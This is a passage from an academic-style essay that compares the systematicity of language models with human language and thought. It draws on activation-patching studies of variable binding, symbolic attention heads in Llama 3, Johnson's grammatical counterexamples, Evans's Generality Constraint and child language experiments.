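To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues used activation patching. They made a copy of each program with a different number at the start of the chain, such as a = 7 instead of a = 5. Then, as the network processed the original, they replaced its activity for one token at one layer with its activity from the copy. If the answer changed from 5 to 7, that token was carrying the number at that layer.

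The number travels forwards through the network, whereas a person would probably start from c and work backwards. In the short program, the 5 would move from line 3 to the "a" on line 4, then to the "b" on line 6, then to the "c" in the query, and finally to the colon, where the network gives its answer. Patching single attention heads showed which ones move the number (head 6.5 is the fifth head in layer 6).

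| Step | Main attention heads |
|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| To the colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third hop, so the network doesn't have a completely separate mechanism for each hop.

The network also seems to represent variable names and numbers separately. In the activity at the right-hand side of a line, Wu and colleagues found 10 components that carry the number and 26 that carry the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the number components between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87%. The activity on line 4 therefore works roughly like a record with two fields, one holding "b" and the other "5".

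Information in this transformer passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activity on lines 1 to 6 is the same whether line 7 asks for c or for f. The network therefore has to carry values along the distracting chains too. This casts doubt on Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the network tracks only what it needs for the answer. They based it on classifiers trained to read the values of all the variables from the activity at the end of a line, the best of which got only 31% of the assigned variables right. More likely, the values are spread over the lines that mention them, so a classifier that looks at a single token will miss most of them.

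The account of the mechanism is also incomplete for the longest chains. In four-hop programs, patching single tokens had no effect after the second line of the chain, although the network still answered these programs correctly.

### The shortcut that stayed

The line-2 shortcut faded during training, but the line-1 shortcut survived. When the answer is on line 1, the network usually moves the number straight to the colon in its first layers, without following the chain. At the end of training, patching the colon at layer 2 still changed the answer in over 80% of these programs. The network uses the general mechanism when the number on line 1 would be wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its rule on top of the shortcut. This differs from the usual account of "grokking", in which a network jumps to a general solution after a delay and then discards its superficial heuristics.

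Because the network kept the shortcut, it made errors when Wu and colleagues tested it on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high at every length if the answer was on line 2 or later, but if it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. In a ten-line program, the network can therefore follow a chain that starts on line 3 but often fails on one that starts on line 1, even if both have the same number of hops.

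This gap in the cluster is real and a heuristic causes it, but the same network has a mechanism that handles the rest. An examiner who saw only the failures would wrongly conclude that the network had only heuristics. So gaps don't show that a model lacks a general rule, even when they are stable and a heuristic causes them.

### New pairs and longer chains

To check whether the rule works for any variable and value, Wu and colleagues removed a tenth of the 260 possible pairs, such as a = 5, from the training programs. The network learned just as well and handled the missing pairs. But it had seen every letter and digit in the same positions with other partners, so the test required only what Hadley called weak systematicity. A stricter test would introduce a letter the network had never seen. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved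 that transformers can extend a rule to unseen symbols in tasks with two possible answers, but only with "astonishingly large training data".

The network also did well on chains of up to 13 hops, even though it was trained on at most four, provided the answer was not on line 1 or 2. This is puzzling because a network with 12 layers can't follow 13 hops at one hop per layer. Either it joins several hops together in a way that the heads described above don't account for, or it gets the answer by other means.

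The network may have other ways to get the right answer, because a longer chain leaves less room for distractors. Wu and colleagues don't give the length of these programs. If they had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain starting on line 3 or later would leave only one distracting line besides the first two. The program would then contain at most four numbers, and the last of them would often be the right answer.

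### Whether following a chain is inference

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, propose a standard for inference that doesn't require consciousness or deliberation. They call the basic step a bare inferential transition. A step from state A to state B meets the standard under three conditions:

- A and B have parts in the way that sentences do. "Bananas are often yellow" divides into meaningful parts in some ways and not others, while any piece of a picture of a banana still shows part of the banana.
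- A rule built into the system leads from A to B because of how their parts are arranged, whatever the parts are about.
- No other factor is responsible for the step.

Going from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" can count as reasoning, but a learned association between bananas and yellow can't. Someone who discovers that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow, but the association will fade only after they repeatedly experience one without the other.

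Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment as evidence that people take such steps unconsciously. Participants read "if p then q" and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, masked so that they didn't notice it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q instead didn't make p easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both.

The network's step from "b = a" and "a = 5" to "b = 5" depends only on how the symbols are arranged. As long as the variables keep their values, the step follows the logical rule that equals can replace equals. The network's separate components for names and numbers give some support to the idea that its internal states have parts. Millière and Buckner call the mechanism a clear case of computation that doesn't depend on content. But they leave open whether it is a bare inferential transition, even though Millière worked on the original study. They think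 that depends on whether the internal states are sentence-like enough and whether the rule is as robust as a built-in one.

By this standard, the network draws no inference when it answers by the line-1 shortcut, even if the answer is right. But its errors on short programs don't necessarily show that it lacks the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a failure as a performance error if another system interrupts the one that has the rule, and they allow that a built-in rule may describe only a small share of what a mind does. A defender could therefore say that the network also has the rule for chains from line 1, but the shortcut interrupts it. Switching off the route from line 1 to the colon would test this, because the general mechanism should then take over if the defender is right. Wu and colleagues don't report such a test.

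If the network has the rule, it may only implement a classical architecture, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argue in the second half of their dilemma. Its states have something like parts, and its operations respond to how those parts are arranged. Vegner and colleagues argue that a network would overcome the challenge if it behaved systematically without systematic representations, but this network seems to have such representations. However, a purely classical description would predict equal success for chains from line 1 and line 3. Predicting the network's actual behavior also requires knowing about the shortcut. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the classical part explains the successes and the shortcut is interference, and the experiment does not refute that answer.

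They would still need to explain where the classical part came from, since nobody built it in. A full explanation needs both the mechanism and the training. The ability to handle a = 5 comes with the ability to handle a = 7 because the same heads move both numbers, and the network developed this mechanism because the shortcuts failed on almost half of the programs.

### Binding and roles in models trained on text

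Models trained on ordinary text also bind things together, even though nobody balances that text to defeat shortcuts. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that sufficiently large Pythia and Llama models mark an entity and its attribute with the same identifier, a vector added to the activity for both. In "Alice is friendly, Bob is tall", Alice and "friendly" share one identifier, while Bob and "tall" share another. When asked about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute that shares his identifier. Wu and colleagues recount that Feng and Steinhardt could also transplant identifiers from one task to another.

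Such identifiers partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that a network with separate features for each person can't hold two facts at once. One identifier can link John to Mary and another can link Bill to Sally. But a shared identifier doesn't record who loves whom within a pair, so the network needs another way to represent that.

In 2024, Feng, Steinhardt and Stuart Russell developed a method for reading these bindings from a model's activity. The bindings stayed fairly accurate even when bias or a deliberate attack made the model's answers wrong, so in those cases the model had the structure but did not use it to answer.

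Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for symbols in the larger Llama 3. They gave it sequences of random words such as "dog cup dog, pen sky pen, hat leaf", where the next word should be "hat". These follow the pattern ABA, while others followed ABB. The model got 95% right, and three kinds of attention heads were involved:

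1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in an example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict whether an A or a B should come next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example.

Yang and colleagues separated roles from words by patching activity between sequences in which the same word had a different role. "Dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog" both end in "dog", which is an A in the first and a B in the second. Patching shifted the model towards the answer for the other pattern. As they ablated the heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Ablating other heads in the same layers had this effect only once almost all heads were gone.

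Yang and colleagues see this as a partial vindication of Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the network succeeds by developing its own symbols. They acknowledge that these symbols are imperfect because the heads' output keeps traces of the particular words, and they suggest this may be why content affects models' reasoning. That would fit the syllogism circuit in GPT-2, which works less well by itself when ordinary words replace letters.

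The task is simple, though. A network only has to detect whether the third word repeats the first or the second, and then copy the matching word from the last pair. A single yes-or-no signal would be enough, and although that signal is independent of content, it is far from a system of symbols that can combine freely. Yang and colleagues also patched only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so they can't tell from this analysis whether the failures, about one prompt in 20, are slips or recur with particular words.

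### When a rule is easier to learn than a list

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task to find out when they learn such roles. They calculated the average activity at the third word for each pattern, and then changed a network's activity z on an ABA problem to

z − (average for ABA) + (average for ABB)

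If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, it should now give the ABB answer. The flip rate is the share of problems on which the answer switched.

The flip rate was much higher when the training data was more varied. With two patterns, it was 0% for a vocabulary of 50 words, 5% for 100, and close to 100% for 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised it from 5% to 95%. Li and Webb took these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. Networks with small vocabularies had solved the task some other way by then, but their flip rate rose sharply if training continued long afterward. This rise resembles the late shift in the variable-binding network.

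In another experiment, some words appeared only as A or only as B during training, so a network could learn the words' usual roles and ignore the pattern. Li and Webb then tested the networks with the roles reversed. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed the test, but networks with 10,000 words passed it. Learning the rule was apparently easier than learning 10,000 separate associations. Defenders of classical architecture say that only classical systems are systematic by default, but here a network came close under the right conditions. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because giving every word a fixed role also brought the flip rate close to zero in the networks where Li and Webb tracked it.

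The design of the network mattered much less. A plain multi-layer perceptron, which has no attention heads, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. Li and Webb found the same on a binding task like the one about Alice and Bob. They don't know how the perceptron does it. Even their transformers developed only the first of the three kinds of heads in Llama 3 and applied the pattern to new words by a different method.

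Ordinary text has a huge vocabulary, which on these results favours a general rule, but it also ties many words to particular roles, which favours shortcuts. For example, doctors treat patients far more often than patients treat doctors. None of these studies followed a model through training on ordinary text to see which effect is stronger.

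## How systematic human language and thought are

Many English words tend to fill particular roles, partly because of the facts they describe, since doctors treat patients more often than the reverse. English grammar also bars some words from positions that very similar words can fill. Johnson (2004), in *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, concluded from such restrictions that natural languages are not systematic, and he doubted that thought is either. If he is right, critics who fault language models for not being systematic are holding them to a standard that people don't meet.

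### Words that can't stand in for each other

Johnson adapts a definition by Robert Cummins, who also argued that systematicity can come from the domain a mind has mastered. Take any two expressions A and B of the same grammatical kind, and any sentence frame C with a gap in it. The language is systematic if, for every such choice,

C(A) is a sentence if and only if C(B) is a sentence.

"John" and "Mary" both fit the frame "… loves the girl", but Johnson gives many frames that fit one word and not another of the same kind. Any one of these refutes the claim that words of the same kind fit all the same frames.

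| Words | English allows | English does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| put, stow | John put his gear down. John stowed his gear. | John put his gear. John stowed his gear down. |
| drench, throw | I drenched the flowers with water. I threw water onto the flowers. | I drenched water onto the flowers. I threw the flowers with water. |
| show, describe | Alice showed Martha the book. | Alice described Martha the book. |
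| each, every | The men each read the book. | The men every read the book. |
| full, fond | The basket is full. | John is fond. |

Verbs fail to fit some sentence patterns for different reasons. "Put" requires a mention of a place, while "stow" doesn't, even though things are always stowed somewhere. "Drench" specifies how the flowers end up but not how the water reached them, while "throw" does the opposite. The obstacle for "describe" is roughly its sound, since the pattern in "showed Martha the book" favours verbs stressed on the first syllable.

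Dividing words into finer kinds could preserve the claim that language is systematic, but Johnson objects that this makes the claim true by definition. If "put" and "stow" behave differently, they belong to different kinds, and the language is systematic over those. The kinds must also explain something other than systematicity. Otherwise, one could equally sort words by whether a woman called Sally likes them, and English would be perfectly "Sally-systematic".

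He then argues that the kinds linguists actually use overlap, as three verbs show.

| Verb | Mary … the meat | The meat … | Mary … |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiled | yes | yes | no |
| ate | yes | no | yes |
| cooked | yes | yes | yes |

(In the last column, Mary is the one preparing or eating the food.) Linguists explain this pattern with two kinds of verb. Causatives, such as "boil", can be used without naming the person who brings about the change, and object-deletion verbs, such as "eat", can be used without naming the thing acted on. "Cook" is both. Three separate kinds would also fit the table, but they would not explain why "cook" can be used like "boil" in one way and like "eat" in another. Johnson's definition requires each word to have one relevant kind, but English words have several. If the definition covers only words that share all their kinds, it becomes a tautology.

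### Gaps in English and gaps in a speaker

The examples are convincing, but they are about a language, while Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with what its speakers can do. Someone who rejects "John put his gear" has learned English correctly, whereas the owner of the phrase book lacks sentences that English allows.

Johnson deliberately asks whether a sentence is grammatical, not whether people can process it. He grants that "the child seems sleeping" has a clear meaning even though speakers reject it. Most of the bad sentences in the first table are also clear. Readers of "Alice described Martha the book", for example, can tell what Alice did. People can therefore understand sentences that their grammar excludes, and their understanding looks more systematic than their grammar.

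Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that it is uncertain exactly how systematic languages are. As Woydt and colleagues point out, they did not expect every expression to get its meaning from its parts. They allowed for idioms, but they also thought that people often overestimate how much context changes the meaning of a word. "Chicken" means an animal in "feed the chicken" and a food in "chicken to eat". If "feed" could make a word for a food mean the animal, people would ordinarily say "feed the pork" when they meant feeding pigs. They don't, so "chicken" has two meanings, and the context selects one. Similarly, a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves one refreshed, but "good" may contribute the same meaning to both phrases, namely that the thing satisfies whatever interest people take in things of its kind.

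These replies defend the idea that words keep their meanings. They don't account for "put" and "stow", where the problem is grammatical. Johnson concedes some truth in his opponents' remark that nobody's knowledge of a language consists of sixty-seven unrelated sentences. He attributes this both to rules of syntax that apply repeatedly to parts of sentences and to the way speakers assign new words to kinds, and he would rather study those directly and forget about systematicity. But rules that apply to parts are more or less what Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing for, so his explanation helps their case.

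Another of Johnson's arguments is a bigger problem for anyone who tests machines. He imagines a network that accepts "John shot Sue", "Sue shot John" and "John loves Sue" but rejects "Sue loves John". The network has not learned English, but one could argue that it has learned a perfectly systematic language in which "John" and "Sue" belong to different categories. A defender could explain any gap in a model's abilities this way unless the examiner decides beforehand which abilities should go together, for reasons that don't depend on the results.

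People could argue at length about where a cluster of ordinary sentences ends, but arithmetic and logic leave much less room for argument. Johnson says the languages of logic and mathematics are the only truly systematic systems of any complexity he knows, because people designed them to be so. His examples therefore hardly affect tests built on sums, syllogisms or chains of variables. They leave open whether people can manage the whole of such a cluster.

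### Whether anyone can think that Caesar is a prime number

According to Johnson, philosophers have given only two reasons for believing that thought is systematic: it resembles language, and its systematicity seems obvious. He thinks the first reason fails because language isn't systematic, and that intuitions about how one's own mind works are often wrong. If people think in an inner language, it could have restrictions as arbitrary as those of English. For example, English speakers can't call Peter "the guy who Sue and carried the piano upstairs together", and have to call him "the guy who Sue carried the piano upstairs with". Similarly, people may be able to form some thoughts only in a roundabout way.

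This is possible, but Johnson's one concrete case is weak. He can imagine a small black box inside a large glass sphere, but not a large glass sphere inside a small black box. The second is hard to picture because it is impossible. But he has to understand it to judge it impossible, so he can think both thoughts even if he can picture only one.

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the claim that thought is systematic its best-known form in 1982. His Generality Constraint requires that anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G they have an idea of, and that b is F, for every b they can think about. Clapp and Duhau note in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that Evans uses this principle to limit what may count as thought, while Fodor treats much the same principle as an observed fact that a theory of the mind has to explain.

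Evans limited the constraint to predicates that suit the subject, so someone who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also wrote that the constraint might be an ideal that people's thinking meets only approximately.

Philosophers still dispute the exemption for category mistakes such as "Caesar is a prime number". Some hold that the sentence is nonsense and expresses no thought. Others, including Elisabeth Camp, hold that people can think it and should be able to. People can draw conclusions from the sentence, for example that some prime number crossed the Rubicon, and they rely on similar conclusions to interpret metaphors such as "Life's but a walking shadow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes three kinds of explanation for why such sentences sound wrong, based on syntax, meaning or the way people use language.

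Absurd combinations don't show that a person lacks one member of a cluster, whichever explanation of the absurdity is right. If the fault lies in syntax or meaning, there is no thought to lack, and if it lies only in use, people can have the thought but have no occasion for it.

A harder problem is what it takes to "have" a thought. Clapp and Duhau compare "Obama passed the health care bill" with "The health care bill passed Obama". Everyone can see that the second is grammatical, but without more context nobody knows what would make it true. If having a thought requires knowing what would make it true, ordinary adults don't satisfy the constraint. If it only requires recognising a grammatical sentence, they satisfy it easily, but little follows about how their thoughts get their meanings. Clapp and Duhau see the same trade-off in what counts as an ability and in how many variants a thinker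 must manage. The stricter the demands, the less likely people are to meet them all. *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010) objects to two arguments for the strong constraint and defends a weaker constraint.

The same trade-off applies to tests of language models. Critics use a double standard if they say a model understands a sentence only if it gets every consequence right, but say people understand it because they recognise the grammar.

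The border of a cluster is disputed in the case of bees. The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggested that a bee may be able to represent nectar 200 metres north of the hive, and the brood chamber as above it, but not nectar 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Bees navigate by the sun outside the hive and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it, and they may be unable to combine the two. Clapp and Duhau reply that the bee then has two systems of representation, each with its own grammar, and that the mixed thought is not well formed in either. This reply would excuse any gap if applied without restraint, like the redescription of Johnson's network, but it is reasonable here because there is independent evidence that bees navigate in two different ways.

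### Sentences nested in the middle

People can fail to understand a sentence even when they know the rules that produce it. In English, a speaker can specify which man moved by putting a clause after the noun, as in "The man the boy kissed moved". Using the same rule to specify which boy gives "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". This sentence is grammatical, but most readers get lost because they have to remember three nouns and match them to verbs in reverse order (the girl hit, the boy kissed, the man moved).

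In 1986, the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland argued against the view that the mind applies rules for nesting clauses without limit. Even at moderate depths of nesting, people do far worse than a program built to apply the rule repeatedly. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore saw no need for a mechanism that handles nesting flawlessly, and thought that a network's ordinary processes might explain what people can do.

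Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with the distinction between competence and performance. They treated it as a familiar fact, without giving measurements, that people often do better with more time, stronger motivation, or pencil and paper. None of these teaches anyone English, so they must help with memory and attention, and people must already have had the knowledge. Fodor and Pylyshyn added that the difficulty comes from having to keep track of unfinished clauses, not from repeated clauses as such. Anyone can follow "This is the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat", where each clause is finished before the next begins.

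A simpler reason nested sentences don't count against human systematicity is that a reader who gets lost in the sentence about the man, the boy and the girl should get just as lost when the three change places. Readers fail on the whole cluster of related sentences at that depth, which Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument allows. The example is therefore a problem only for the older argument from productivity.

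The pencil-and-paper test also works differently for language models than Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. They pointed out that a classical machine can get a longer tape without changing its program, but that giving a network more memory means adding units, which makes it a different network. A language model that writes out its steps can use its own text as extra memory while its weights stay the same. Examiners can therefore test which of a model's failures disappear when it has room to work, as they can with a person. Written reasoning nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse recall, but it did not stop models from subtracting Oliver's small kiwis.

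People and models that succeed when working on paper could also be using a method they invented on the spot. If they still fail with the extra resources, that doesn't prove they lack the ability. Vegner and colleagues observe that one part of a network may represent a structure correctly while a later part ignores that structure and produces a wrong answer.

### Degrees of novelty

If systematicity comes in degrees, a test needs a way to state them. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, described three levels. A weakly systematic learner can handle familiar words in familiar positions, and a strongly systematic one can also handle them in new positions. Between the two, a quasi-systematic learner can handle a sentence inside another, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if it has met each word of the inner sentence in the same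 position in a simple sentence, such as "Jane saw Tom".

Hadley used these levels to question the success of a network by Mark St. John and James McClelland, which assigned roles such as agent and action to the parts of sentences. The language had 10 nouns and 10 verbs, and each verb had an active and a passive form, so there were 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and got 97% of the other 250 right. But each noun is the first word of 200 sentences. For the network never to have seen a given noun there in training, all 200 would have to be among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely if those were chosen at random. The network had almost certainly seen every word in every position, so the test could show only weak systematicity.

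Vegner and colleagues apply the same analysis to SCAN, the test in which networks turn commands into actions. They suspect that the version that divides commands randomly into training and test sets requires only weak systematicity. The version with longer action sequences requires at least the middle level, and the version in which one verb appears only by itself in training is meant to test the strong level, though without nested sentences. By this classification, Lake and Baroni's network passed the hardest version and failed an easier one. Vegner and colleagues conjecture that a strongly systematic network should also be able to handle sequences of any length. Either the conjecture is wrong, or the network's success with the isolated verb did not show strong systematicity.

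### What children do with new words

Hadley argued that people, even very young children, reach the strong level. In the weeks before they begin to combine words, children learn many nouns by asking what things are called. He cites a 1974 experiment by Nancy Katz, Erica Baker and John Macnamara as showing that children understand such words in sentences within minutes of learning them. Children at this stage also often obey simple commands that contain a word in a position where they have never heard it. When they start to combine words, they produce sensible but ungrammatical combinations that no adult has modelled for them.

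Hadley's example of a slightly older child is a girl at the zoo whose mother points and says, "this is an otter". Soon afterwards the girl remarks that this otter is chasing the other one, although she has never heard "otter" used as the subject of a sentence. The story is believable, but Hadley made it up, and nobody can list every sentence a real child has heard. Phillips and Halford report in *Systematicity* that later critics made the same complaint about his whole case. These critics questioned whether the evidence settles the matter either way, since experimenters can hardly control what people already know.

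Hadley's best examples are also all nouns. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that children learn their early verbs one by one, each with its own pattern. A child might regularly mention who is pushing but never who is cutting, because she has not yet noticed that both verbs have a place for the person acting. Children can still use nouns freely across these patterns, so Tomasello's claim is compatible with what Hadley reports. If Tomasello is right, small children are strongly systematic with nouns, while their verbs come close to the isolated abilities of a punctate mind.

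Tomasello relied largely on what children say, and studies of what they understand fit his view less well. In these studies, toddlers of around two hear a made-up verb in a familiar pattern, such as "the duck is blicking the bunny", while they watch two scenes. They tend to look longer at the one in which the duck acts on the bunny. A child who had to learn the pattern separately for each verb would have no reason to prefer either scene. Children may already know the general pattern at this age, with performance limits keeping them from using it reliably in speech. Or they may have only a partial grasp of word order, which is enough to guide where they look but not to build a sentence.

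If children go through a stage of learning verbs one by one, that would be evidence against the idea that thought is systematic from the start. It would matter less for the comparison with fully trained language models, because adults are past that stage. But it would mean that learners become systematic at different times for different kinds of word, much as small networks learned general rules only after long or varied training.

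### An experiment with meaningless strings

Adults' reasoning varies with content, as the card problem and belief bias show. Phillips and Halford report that Tim van Gelder and Lars Niklasson used such results against Fodor and Pylyshyn, since a mind that responded only to structure should reason equally well about every subject. Phillips and Halford ask whether this means that no human thinking depends purely on structure, or whether familiarity and structure both have an effect. To answer this, they rely on an experiment by Halford, Bain and Maybery that removed all familiar content.

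Participants saw a nonsense string such as PEJ together with a shape, and had to predict which string would come next. Each task was based on a hidden square with one string at each corner. One shape meant a horizontal move and the other a vertical move, but nobody told the participants this. They went through the eight pairs of string and shape up to six times, with corrections, stopping once they got them all right. Then they started again with new strings and shapes arranged in the same way.

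By the fourth task, 12 participants made an average of 2.00 errors on their first pass through the eight pairs. Someone who had noticed only surface regularities, such as that a string never leads to itself, would average 3.34. Even someone who knew the hidden square and all four strings would average about 1.2, because they would have to guess the first time each shape appeared (with a 2/3 chance of error for the first shape and 1/2 for the second). The participants were therefore closer to using the structure fully than to ignoring it.

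Phillips and Halford are generous in calling this strong evidence for generalisation based on structure. The difference is significant only on a one-sided test (t = 1.89), and an average can't show whether everyone grasped the structure or only some did. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that people have only rules tied to familiar subjects.

### Borders, slips and stable gaps

Those who reply that people are also unsystematic conflate several kinds of evidence. Johnson's verbs show that clusters in English have irregular boundaries. All competent speakers share these boundaries, and a language model should reproduce them too, so they don't excuse a model that fails on cases within a cluster.

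People's trouble with nested sentences, and many of their errors in mental arithmetic, suggest that they slip or run out of memory, since they can usually recover when given time and paper. Some of the errors people made in Lake and Baroni's invented language may have the same causes, while others may be consistent misreadings.

The reply depends on people having stable gaps for specific items, and there is little evidence that they do. None of the evidence describes a healthy adult who regularly understands aRb but not bRa when the two are equally long and familiar. Children's early verbs may be an example, but a temporary one. The best candidate among adults is the card problem. People who know which drinkers to check still choose the wrong cards when the rule is about letters and numbers, and taking longer hardly helps. But that gap covers a broad range of unfamiliar content, unlike the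 gaps of a network that does far worse when the new word means yellow, or that can repeat a colour three or five times but not four.

The evidence is limited partly because few experiments could have found such gaps. The belief-bias experiments with students, for instance, did not repeat any argument. The claim that adults have no gaps of this kind still rests largely on everyday experience. That experience is extensive and hard to dismiss for simple sentences, but it provides little evidence about syllogisms.

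If systematicity comes in degrees, a model with gaps has less of it than a model without them, but may still have some. A critic who denies that the model reasons must then say how much systematicity reasoning requires, without excluding most adults facing the card problem. This is a good reason to drop the all-or-nothing version of the test.

Human failures don't show that people and models differ only in degree. Someone who slips on an item still has the ability it tests, while a model that consistently fails the item may not. If nearly all human failures within a cluster are slips, the contrast that critics draw still holds, at least for models that keep failing when they have room to work through the problem.

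Defenders of the models therefore have to show either that adults also keep failing particular members of a cluster whose other members they have mastered, or that the models' failures disappear under the same conditions as people's. They also have to accept clusters that the examiner fixed in advance. Critics have to test people on the items that models fail, which Goodale and Mascarenhas admit they have not done, and show that people don't keep failing the same ones.

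Critics also need to explain how people perform on the card problem. They can argue that the versions with drinkers and with letters are different tasks, so succeeding at one and failing at the other does not reveal a gap within a cluster of related abilities. That may well be correct, but they must then allow defenders to make the same argument when a change of wording gives a model a different task.
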